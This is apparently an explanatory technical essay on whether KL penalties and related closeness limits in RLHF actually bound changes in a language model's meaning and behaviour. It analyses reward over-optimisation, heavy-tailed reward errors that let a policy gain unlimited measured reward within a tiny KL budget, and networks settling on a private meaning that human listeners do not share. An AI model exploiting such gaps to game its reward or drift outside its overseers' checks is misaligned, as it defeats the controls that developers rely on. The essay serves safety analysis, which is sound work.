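# Do closeness constraints in output or latent space bound semantic drift?

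## What closeness constraints and semantic drift are

A closeness constraint is a rule in the training or testing of an AI model that keeps some numerical distance small. The distance may be between the model and an earlier model, between the model and its own last version, or between an altered input and the original. Developers use such rules for several practical reasons, most of which rest on the expectation that a model that has changed only a little numerically has changed only a little in what it means and does. Semantic drift, which they hope to avoid, is a shift in what a model's outputs mean or in how the model behaves. Whether limiting the distance also limits the drift is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on which distance is limited.

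Counting changed words can misjudge how much a sentence's meaning has changed. "Do not take the tablets with food" adds only two words to "Take the tablets with food" but gives the opposite advice. "Have a meal when you swallow your pills" shares no words with the original but gives the same advice. A measure based on changed words would therefore rate the reversed advice as closer to the original than the paraphrase.

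### Training for reward near a reference model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write for a model ρ as

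ρ(x₀ … xₙ₋₁) = ρ(x₀) · ρ(x₁ given x₀) · … · ρ(xₙ₋₁ given x₀ … xₙ₋₂)

A model is a probability distribution over texts. In the sense most used in training, two models are close when they give similar probabilities to the same texts.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example texts. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, each response receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ziegler and colleagues had no formula for the quality they wanted from a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, so they asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a passage, trained a second network to predict those choices, and used this "reward model" to score the language model's output. This method is called reinforcement learning from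 human feedback (RLHF).

Left to itself, the procedure goes wrong quickly. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment with no further restraint, their model produced strings such as "easily easily easily!". So they subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The resulting objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

Here x is a prompt from the training collection, y is the response of the model in training, and r(x, y) is the reward for that response. E stands for the average over prompts and responses. The model in training is π, called the policy. The reference model ρ is a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one from which training began; many papers write it as π₀ or π with the subscript "ref". KL(π ‖ ρ) is the KL divergence between the two models' responses, averaged over prompts, and β is a positive number that converts divergence into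 units of reward. The term β KL(π ‖ ρ) is a KL penalty. A KL budget instead caps the divergence, and training maximises reward within that limit.

For a single response, the penalty is β · ln(π(y given x) / ρ(y given x)). For one summarisation task, Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's outputs and set β to 0.1. At that setting, a response that training has made 148 times as likely loses 0.5 points, or half a standard deviation of reward, because ln(148) is about 5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which computes the log-ratio at each token, spreads the penalty along the response and adds the reward at the end. Either way, the formula includes the two probabilities but no measure of content, so a response that reverses the advice on the tablets loses the same amount as one that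 merely rewords it if training has made both responses more likely by the same factor.

Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied; it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid; and in their style tasks it keeps the text coherent and on topic, which the human raters had not been asked to judge. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, add that the trouble does not come only from bad rewards. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the best policy without a penalty would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. With the penalty, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward:

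best π(y given x) = ρ(y given x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, so does this policy, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. That excludes very little in practice, since language models give almost every string of tokens some positive probability. And between two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, the reward alone decides.

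Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the KL penalty against a reference model as the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026, but it is no longer universal. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models on long chains of reasoning, drops the penalty on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. It also replaces the reward model with an automatic check of the final answer. Dropping the penalty seems to have a drawback. In the experiments in *APO* (2025), the model without it did better on reasoning tasks at most training steps, but the model with it did consistently better on general benchmarks. A KL limit also doesn't fix a faulty reward, because training still pursues the same wrong score within a smaller region. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore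 argues against treating the penalty as a cure for over-optimisation, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls.

### The distances

KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken over outputs of the first:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y))

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a patient asks about the tablets and only two answers are possible. The reference model ρ answers "with food", which is correct, with probability 0.99 and "not with food" with probability 0.01. After training, π gives them 0.90 and 0.10. Then

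KL(π ‖ ρ) = 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats

KL(ρ ‖ π) = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.10) ≈ 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.071 nats

The KL divergence between the same two models is about twice as large in one direction as in the other, which is one reason the common phrase "KL distance" is imprecise, as Lambert notes. RLHF normally uses KL(π ‖ ρ), or "reverse KL", which is large when the new model often produces text that the reference model gives a low probability. The opposite direction, KL(ρ ‖ π), is large when the new model gives a very low probability to text that the reference model often produces.

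If the reference model ρ gave the wrong answer one time in a hundred and training made π always give it, KL(π ‖ ρ) would be ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training so that the divergence settled at 6 nats for one style task and 10 nats for another, over continuations of 24 tokens. Both figures are large enough to allow a complete reversal of the advice.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one event:

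TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

It is symmetric and never exceeds 1. In the tablet example it is 0.09 after the partial change and 0.99 after the complete one.

Other distances compare vectors, which are lists of numbers. The Lp norm measures the length of a vector v of changes, for example the changes to each pixel of an image:

‖v‖ₚ = (Σ |vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the Lp length is ordinary straight-line length. As p grows without limit, it becomes L-infinity, the size of the largest single change. The choice of p matters. For example, changing each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.01 and changing one of them by 1 both give an L2 length of 1, but the L-infinity length is 0.01 for the first change and 1 for the second.

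For text, researchers often compare embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to words or sentences, by the angle between them. Cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖₂ ‖v‖₂)

It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Feature distance compares two models from the inside, through their activation vectors on the same inputs. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, define it over N inputs as

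d = (1/N) Σ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ₀(xᵢ)‖₂²

where Φ₀(xᵢ) holds the original model's activations on input xᵢ and Φ(xᵢ) those of the fine-tuned model. They join activations from several layers, because preserving the last layer alone did little to stop the models they studied from losing the ability to recognise things outside the new task. They also considered the distance between the two models' weights and preferred features, since it is easy to construct two sets of weights that lie far apart and produce nearly the same outputs. Feature distance has a limit of its own: it compares the models only on the inputs that someone chose to feed in.

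### Where the limit applies and what it starts from

These distances apply at different places in a system. A limit on inputs restricts how far a tester or attacker may alter an image or text from its original form before the model receives it. The model itself might not change. A limit on outputs restricts the probabilities a model gives to responses, as the KL penalty does. A limit on hidden layers restricts the activations between input and output, and usually uses feature distance.

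When the model changes, the starting point can be a fixed reference model or the version just before the latest update. The two are easy to confuse because both use the same KL formula. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, originally measured distance from the previous version, whereas RLHF almost always adds a penalty on distance from the initial fine-tuned model. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) writes the two as a pair of KL penalties. The penalty towards the fixed reference is meant to preserve earlier knowledge and discourage exploitation of the reward model. The penalty towards the last version, whose starting point moves with the model, is meant to keep training stable and is a form of trust region, a limit on how far one update may move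 the model.

### Semantic drift and the two errors of a distance

If semantic drift is defined as a distance, capping that distance bounds drift by definition. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for safeguarding models that repeatedly improve themselves, defines semantic drift as half of one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an old and a new response. A cap on that number limits "semantic drift" in this sense, however much the meaning has changed. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) defines the related notion of language drift as a KL divergence from the distribution of human language, which it treats as unknown and does not try to compute. But a reader can recognise the paper's example of drift without calculating a divergence. In its written reasoning, a small model trained only on whether its final answers were correct confuses the cost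 of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

Semantic drift here means a change in what outputs mean or in what a model does, as judged by people or by a stated behavioural test. For single sentences, the test can be whether two texts entail each other. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) automates this test and reports that the automated version sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. For a whole model, the test may be a set of questions or tasks given before and after training. Only this second kind of test would detect emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task.

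Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested whether people could understand a speaker network's captions. The speaker described one of two pictures, and a listener had to pick which one it was. Human listeners chose correctly 78% of the time with the speaker's original captions. After training for reward without a KL term, the captions became ungrammatical ("it is camping camping") and human accuracy dropped to 62%. Adding a KL term made the captions grammatical again, but one wrongly placed a character on a tent, and human accuracy reached only 69%. In another experiment, the speaker could only choose among true captions that people had written. Even so, as the researchers let training change more parts of the speaker and its partner network, the partner's accuracy rose from 88% to 96% while human accuracy fell from 92% to 88%.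 In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the partner still picked the right one, so the two networks had evidently settled on a private meaning for the sentence.

A distance can fail as a measure of semantic drift in two ways. It can be small when the meaning has changed greatly (a missed change) or large when the meaning has not changed at all (a false alarm). Missed changes are the serious error for anyone who relies on a closeness constraint for safety, because the constraint allows them. False alarms mean that the constraint also forbids harmless rewording and perhaps useful learning.

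Ziegler and colleagues report that a coding bug at OpenAI flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so that training pursued negative sentiment while still holding the model near natural language. Staying near natural language did not prevent a drastic change in content, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. The text remained fluent, "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The accident had no controls, but it does show that a model can stay fluent when its training objective is reversed.

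Embeddings make both errors. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), harmlessly inserting "very well" into a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, while a negation gave 0.98. "I saw the doctor" and "I took a trip to the hospital", an example from *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023), have similar meanings but share almost no wording. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested software that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning and raises an alarm when cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.9608, and the check caught none of 56 edits that broke the meaning.

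Frias attributes the problem to how people write. In his texts, a reversal shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original (the tablet sentences share five of seven, or 71%), while a faithful full rewrite shared about 6%. With these natural differences in wording, the reversal moved the embedding less than the rewrite did in all 180 comparisons. When he matched the pairs for shared wording, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The test sets were small and had a single annotator, but the results suggest that some embeddings do register a reversal, and that the amount of changed wording usually has a larger effect.

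## What a limit on KL divergence proves about behaviour

A cap on the KL divergence between two models also caps how far the meanings of their responses can shift, even though the formula for KL divergence contains no measure of content. The proof takes only a few lines. A KL limit therefore cannot fail in quite the way that the embedding threshold in Frias's tests did. The strength of the guarantee depends on the size of the cap, and caps of the size common in training often rule out very little.

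### Meaning and wording

Fix a prompt, and sort every possible response into classes so that two responses share a class when they mean the same thing. A model's probability for a meaning is then the sum of its probabilities for all the wordings in that class, which is how *Semantic Uncertainty* computes it. If c is the class of response y, then π(y) = π(c) · π(y given c). The same holds for the reference model ρ, so the log-ratio in the KL formula splits into two terms:

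ln(π(y) / ρ(y)) = ln(π(c) / ρ(c)) + ln(π(y given c) / ρ(y given c))

Averaging over the responses that π writes gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = KL between classes + Σ π(c) · (KL within class c)

The KL between classes compares how often the two models express each meaning, and the KL within a class compares how they word it. Since KL divergence is never negative, the KL between classes cannot exceed the total.

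*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) uses the same equation for AI agents. In that paper, a class contains every output that makes the software carry out the same operation, such as a JSON object and a function call that run the same query. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) proves a more general form of the inequality, in which the step from output to decision may be random. This covers ambiguous answers that readers interpret differently.

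Suppose a reference model gives the correct advice about the tablets 99% of the time. It words that advice as "Take the tablets with food" in 98% of cases and "Have a meal when you swallow your pills" in the other 2%. After training, the model is correct 90% of the time, and its correct answers use the first wording in 2% of cases and the second in 98%. Its wrong answers keep their old wording. The change in advice contributes 0.14 nats, as before. The change in wording contributes 0.90 × 0.96 × ln(49), or about 3.4 nats. The total KL divergence is therefore 3.5 nats, and 96% of it comes from a change of phrasing that would make no difference to a patient.

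A large KL divergence is no evidence that meaning has changed, because pure rewording can produce one too. If the trained model had stayed correct 99% of the time, the swap in wording alone would have produced a divergence of 3.7 nats. Making the wrong advice as common as the right advice requires only 1.6 nats.

Changes in behaviour, rather than harmless rewording, can account for most or all of the KL divergence. Mu and colleagues point out that if the reward depends only on the operation carried out, the best policy words each operation as the reference model would, since rewording increases the divergence without increasing the reward. At that optimum, all of the divergence comes from changes in what the model does. In practice, training stops short of the optimum and rewards often favour a particular style, so how much of the divergence comes from rewording has to be measured.

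Measuring the split requires sorting the responses into classes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes the usual method, which compares each new response with the existing classes, adds it to a class if each entails the other, and otherwise opens a new class. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that automatic sorting of this kind agreed with a human annotator on roughly 80% to 89% of pairs. The upper bound holds however the responses are sorted, including the way a perfect judge would sort them, so a developer can rely on it without sorting anything.

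However, the sorting must be the same for both models. In Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, for instance, the listener network changed along with the speaker. A limit on the speaker's KL divergence does not restrict changes in how the listener interprets the words.

### The ceiling on a single event

Now sort the responses into just two classes, those in which some event happens and those in which it does not. The event can be anything that a judge could decide from the response: it recommends a dangerous dose, say, or contains a command that deletes files. If the reference model produces the event with probability q and the trained model with probability p, the KL between the two classes is

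d(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and it cannot exceed KL(π ‖ ρ). Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, build a family of bounds on this reduction and extend it to any score between 0 and 1, so p and q can also be average ratings from a grader.

To find the highest p that a KL limit allows, raise p from q until d(p, q) reaches the limit. No formula gives the answer directly, but a computer finds it easily. Here is what it takes to raise an event that has a probability of one in a million under the reference model:

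- to 1%: 0.01 · ln(10,000) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats
- to 50%: 0.5 · ln(500,000) + 0.5 · ln(0.5) ≈ 6.56 − 0.35 = 6.2 nats
- to certainty: ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats

So an event can become 10,000 times as likely while the KL divergence stays below a tenth of a nat. The event's log-ratio is large, but the KL divergence weights it by the event's probability under the new model, which is still only 1%.

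This ceiling is the lowest that can be proved from the KL divergence alone, because a model can reach it exactly. The model does so by multiplying the probability of every response that contains the event by one factor, and the probability of every other response by another. The relative probabilities within each group then stay the same, so all of the divergence comes from the change in the event's probability.

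Making a behaviour certain takes ln(1/q) nats, where q is its probability under the reference model. A budget of K nats therefore lets a model always do anything that the reference model does with a probability of at least e^(−K). Ziegler and colleagues let the divergence settle at 6 and 10 nats in their style tasks, which is enough for a model to always do something the reference model does once in about 400 or 22,000 responses, respectively. Some experiments in reward training allow 20 nats, which is enough for something the reference model does once in 485 million responses.

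Reversing an ordinary preference takes much less KL divergence than bringing about a one-in-a-million event. For a choice between two options, Park calculates the KL needed to bring the favoured option down to 50%. It is 0.51 nats if the model originally chose that option 90% of the time, 1.61 nats if 99% and 2.76 nats if 99.9%. Park then tested whether these figures predict how firmly a model holds to a recommendation, by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 20 business dilemmas and adding pressures such as looming bankruptcy. At least one pressure reversed the recommendation in two of the four dilemmas where the figure was below 0.3 nats, and in none of the nine where it was above 1 nat. The trend fits, though the samples are small. The experiment also imposed no cap, so its "budget" describes the model's resistance to prompting, and one would expect a near-certain preference to be hard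 to reverse anyway.

Removing a behaviour entirely can take even less KL divergence: ln(1/(1 − q)), where q is the behaviour's probability under the reference model. A model that mentions a drug interaction in 10% of its responses can stop mentioning it with a divergence of 0.11 nats. Even an ability that succeeds 90% of the time can disappear at 2.3 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small KL divergence implies that the reference model's capabilities are largely preserved. That implication holds if "small" means a small fraction of a nat, but not at the several nats common in training.

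### Tokens and whole responses

All these figures are for a whole response. The chain rule also works token by token, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) sets out:

KL of the whole response = E[Σ KL between the two models' next-token probabilities]

where the sum runs over the tokens of a response and the average is over responses that π writes. Some systems divide the KL by the length of the response, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and the result can look reassuringly small. Spread over 500 tokens, the 13.8 nats that make a one-in-a-million event certain come to 0.028 nats per token. Over a 5,000-token chain of reasoning, they come to 0.0028. A per-token figure therefore guarantees nothing about behaviour until one multiplies it by the length.

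If the KL divergence never exceeds ε at any token, the total is at most ε times the expected number of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves a version of this for text that two models take turns writing, and notes that the average divergence per token is typically far below ε when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

The sum is the same wherever in the response the divergence occurs. The divergence may be spread over hundreds of tokens, or almost all of it may fall on one, such as the "not" in the advice about the tablets. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) makes this explicit for models that check their own reasoning. Each attempt at a solution contributes many terms to the KL penalty, while the decision to stop or try again takes one token and so contributes one term.

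*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) goes further and argues that the penalty favours changes concentrated in a few tokens. In the training it analyses, the reward depends only on whether the final answer agrees with the majority of the model's own answers. Every altered token adds to the penalty, so the paper reasons that changing only the few answer tokens would keep the penalty lowest. But the proof counts the tokens that add to the penalty without comparing how much each adds. Suppose the reference model gives a particular wrong answer once in 100 attempts, nearly always after faulty reasoning. When its reasoning is sound, it gives that answer only once in a million times. Making the answer certain requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats if training steers the reasoning towards it, and almost 13.8 if training changes only the answer. Whether concentrated change carries a smaller penalty therefore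 depends on how strongly the reasoning determines the answer.

How a developer implements the penalty also matters. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares two versions. One penalizes the KL of the whole response, so each token's penalty includes all the divergence that follows it. The other penalizes each token only for its own divergence, so an early word that leads to large divergence later isn't penalized for it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* describes this per-token version as a popular implementation. The ceilings apply to both versions because they depend only on the trained model's total KL, but a developer who uses the per-token version should measure that total directly.

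### What an average over prompts hides

So far we have considered a single fixed prompt. Training uses many prompts and, as Beirami and colleagues note, in practice it can use only the KL divergence averaged over a set of them. Suppose training makes a one-in-a-million event certain on 1% of prompts and changes nothing on the rest. The KL divergence is 13.8 nats on the affected prompts and zero elsewhere, so the average is 0.14 nats.

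Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that the average KL bounds the average rate of the event. With an average of 0.14 nats and a reference rate of one in a million, the rate over all prompts cannot exceed about 1.6%. This bound still allows every patient who asks about one particular drug to get the dangerous answer, if those questions make up 1% of prompts. The average does limit how many prompts can change this much, because if more than 1% of them had a divergence of 13.8 nats or more, the average would exceed 0.14.

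A limit on average KL gives no formal guarantee for prompts outside the measured set, because they contribute nothing to the average, however much the model's responses to them have changed. It can prove something about behaviour in use only if the prompts in use overlap with those in the set. For example, if no prompt is more than 100 times as common in use as in the measured set, the average KL in use is at most 100 times the measured average, so a measured average of 0.14 nats allows up to 14 nats in use.

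Mu and colleagues found that the same weights can be very close to a target policy on one set of prompts and far from it on another set with the same content. They trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, to operate simple web pages. For these tasks they could compute the best possible policy exactly, and they measured the model's distance from it with a scaled KL divergence. On the prompt format used in training, the distance was 0.015 and the model completed 85.0% of its tasks. When they reversed the order of the fields in the prompt, leaving the contents and the correct decisions unchanged, the distance rose to 0.484 and success fell to 19.2%. Not every format change did damage, since success was 86.0% when the menu of actions was shown as a list. The experiment doesn't directly test a KL penalty, because it measured distance to an ideal policy rather than to a reference model.

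### Pinsker's inequality

Papers that turn KL divergence into a statement about behaviour often use Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance:

TV(π, ρ) ≤ √(KL(π ‖ ρ) / 2)

It is convenient because it requires no knowledge of q. At 0.02 nats, for instance, no event can become more than 10 percentage points more or less likely. But total variation distance never exceeds 1, and the right-hand side reaches 1 at 2 nats. Above that the inequality is empty. In Canonne (2022), *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, the remedy is a less familiar result, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound:

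TV(π, ρ) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(π ‖ ρ)))

This bound stays below 1 for any finite KL divergence and is at most √2 times the bound from Pinsker's inequality. But for a rare event, both are much weaker than the single-event ceiling, because they must hold for every event, including those that were already common. The table gives the highest probability each bound allows for an event that starts at one in a million.

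| KL divergence of the whole response | Single-event ceiling | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.082 nats | 1% | 20% | 28% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 71% | 80% |
| 2 nats | 18% | no limit | 93% |
| 6.2 nats | 50% | no limit | 99.9% |
| 13.8 nats | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states more generally that the two-class formula, solved numerically, is always at least as tight as the simpler bounds derived from it. For a quick estimate, Gerchinovitz and colleagues give p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q). This bound is exact when the true ceiling is 50%, but at 0.082 nats it gives 5.6% when the true ceiling is 1%.

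### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also pursue reward without training. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. The procedure amounts to a new policy, and its KL divergence from the reference model is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 that is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats.

The formula follows if no two responses are the same or have equal scores. Let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given one. For a single random response, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n · uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of ln u is −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n), which is the formula. If responses repeat, several values of u lead to the same response. Merging those values can lower the KL divergence but cannot raise it, for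 the same reason that this holds when merging wordings into meanings.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. At n = 1,000, this means every response must have a probability far below one in a million, which is plausible for a long essay but not for a multiple-choice answer.

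In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) study a softer version of best-of-n that picks among the n responses at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely. They prove that it never moves further from the reference model than the reward-weighted policy it approximates, which is the kind of policy that is optimal under a KL penalty. Ordinary best-of-n is the limiting case that always picks the highest-scoring response.

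The best-of-n formula holds for every prompt, including untested ones, unlike a limit on average KL in training. Best-of-n also makes no response more than n times as likely as before. This cap on probability ratios is a stronger guarantee than a limit on KL divergence, which caps only their average logarithm. For example, a limit of 5.9 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-1,000, would allow a one-in-a-million event to become 48% likely. But best-of-1,000 can return that event only if it appears in at least one of the 1,000 samples, which has a probability of about 0.1%.

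### How small the budget has to be

To prove that an event with a starting probability of one in a million will stay below one in a thousand, a developer must keep the KL divergence of the whole response under 0.006 nats, or about 0.000012 nats per token over 500 tokens. The ceiling on the event's probability is lower for rarer events, but it falls slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the starting probability, q. With a KL limit of 1 nat, the ceiling is 9.5% for an event that starts at one in a million and 2.4% for one that starts at one in 10²⁰.

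The developer must also know q, the probability that the reference model produces the event. To be 95% confident that q is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million responses from the reference model with no instance of the event, all to the kinds of prompt that users will send. If q has been measured on the right prompts, the reference model almost never produces the event, and the total budget is a small fraction of a nat, then a KL limit proves that the event will stay uncommon on average over those prompts. A budget of ln(1/q) or more allows the event in every response.

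## Proofs about limits stricter than KL

A KL limit lets a response become enormously more likely as long as it stays rare. Other measures of distance give such changes more weight. Some limits based on these measures block harmful changes that a KL limit allows, but they also block more changes that are harmless or useful.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The gap matters most when a rare response can earn a very large reward by mistake. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. The effect of a KL penalty then depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Financial returns are a standard example, while the normal distribution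 is light-tailed.

Suppose that under the reference model the chance of a reward above t is 1/t², for t of 1 or more. Rewards above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². If training raises this to 0.1% and leaves everything else in proportion, the KL divergence is

0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

The change adds at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to a mean reward that was previously 2. Rewards further out in the tail require even less KL for the same gain. Giving rewards above a billion a probability of one in a million also adds at least 1,000, at a KL of only 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any target mean reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. A limit on total variation distance would do no better, since the first change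 moves only 0.1% of the probability.

If true quality V is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference model's as the KL divergence approaches zero, so the policy gets unlimited measured reward with no real gain in quality. The same proof applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, so if the damage done by the reference model's responses is heavy-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence can still do unlimited damage on average.

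A KL limit constrains reward more tightly when the reward has light tails. If the chance of a reward above t is e^(−t), a policy needs about 1,000 nats to get a reward above a million 0.1% of the time, and 0.02 nats can raise the mean reward by at most 0.21. Optimisation can then improve true quality. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If error is independent of quality, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, so the policy favours quality exactly as it would with a perfect reward and the same β. Kwa and colleagues prove that average quality then grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided quality has no upper limit. For example, if V and X are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL limit of 10 nats allows average quality to rise by 3.2 standard deviations, compared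 with 4.5 for an error-free reward.

The result can fail without the independence assumption. In a counterexample from the same paper, quality is normally distributed and the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only responses within one standard deviation of average quality have any error. The highest scores then go to responses of near-average quality with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to where it started. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why over-optimisation occurs in practice even though reward models appear light-tailed.

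They tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Meta's Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched directly for strings with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and add less than 0.03 to the mean reward. These results are decent evidence of light tails in those two models, but weaker evidence about rewards tied to real-world outcomes such as profit. Clipping such rewards removes the heavy tail, but it also gives a trading agent no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

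The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist within the limit. Ordinary training reinforces responses that the model samples, and a response with a probability of 10⁻¹² would almost certainly never be sampled. Kwa and colleagues think a standard KL penalty is more likely to let both reward and divergence grow than to produce one of these near-zero-KL policies. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL cap, because once a policy has found a faulty response, making the fault more extreme may raise the score more than improving quality would.

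### Capping the probability ratio

A ratio cap limits how much more likely any response can become:

π(y given x) ≤ c · ρ(y given x) for every response y

Summing over the responses in which an event happens shows that no event, including the expression of a particular meaning, can become more than c times as likely.

With c = 10, an event with a starting probability of one in a million can rise to at most one in 100,000. The cap also limits the mean reward when rewards are heavy-tailed. In the 1/t² example, a cap of 10 means the mean can rise from 2 to at most 6.3.

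The idea comes from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who proposed "quantilizers" as an alternative to agents that maximise a score. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that is told to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* defines a quantilizer as an agent that instead picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a base distribution. If the fraction is one tenth, every response in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely and the rest become impossible.

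No other policy earns more reward under the same cap, because the quantilizer moves as much probability to the best responses as the cap allows. For any non-negative cost function, including one the developer overlooked, its average cost is at most c times the reference model's. Conversely, any policy with this guarantee for every such cost function must obey the ratio cap, since a cost function could penalize just one response.

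Best-of-n sampling stays within a cap of n, but its responses rank lower on average than those of a quantilizer with the same cap. The best of 10 responses beats about 91% of the reference model's responses on average, while a response from a quantilizer with a cap of 10 beats 95%.

The cap also limits capability. According to *explained simply quantilizers*, a smaller fraction makes the agent more effective and riskier. Suppose a reference model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. With a cap of 100, training cannot raise its success rate above 1%. Reliable success requires a cap of 10,000, which would also allow any harmful behaviour that the reference model shows once in 10,000 responses to become certain.

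The cap also forbids some harmless changes. In the earlier example of advice about tablets, training switched the usual wording of the correct answer, making one harmless phrasing about 45 times as likely, which a cap of 10 would forbid. But the cap limits only increases, so common behaviours can vanish, as they can under a KL limit. For example, a cap of 10 allows a model to stop giving a warning that it used to give in 90% of its responses.

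The cap applies to each response separately, so over a conversation of ten responses, each with a cap of 10, a particular sequence of responses could become 10¹⁰ times as likely.

### Chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence lies between KL divergence and a ratio cap. It averages the probability ratio itself, without the logarithm:

χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · (P(y) / Q(y)) − 1

If an event's probability rises from q to p, the chi-squared divergence is at least (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)). Moving 0.1% of probability to an event that started at 10⁻¹² requires only 0.02 nats of KL but gives a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

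The three limits can be compared fairly by setting each just wide enough to admit the quantilizer with a cap of 10, which has a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. The probability of a one-in-a-million event can then rise to 0.001% under the ratio cap, 0.3% under the chi-squared limit and 20% under the KL limit.

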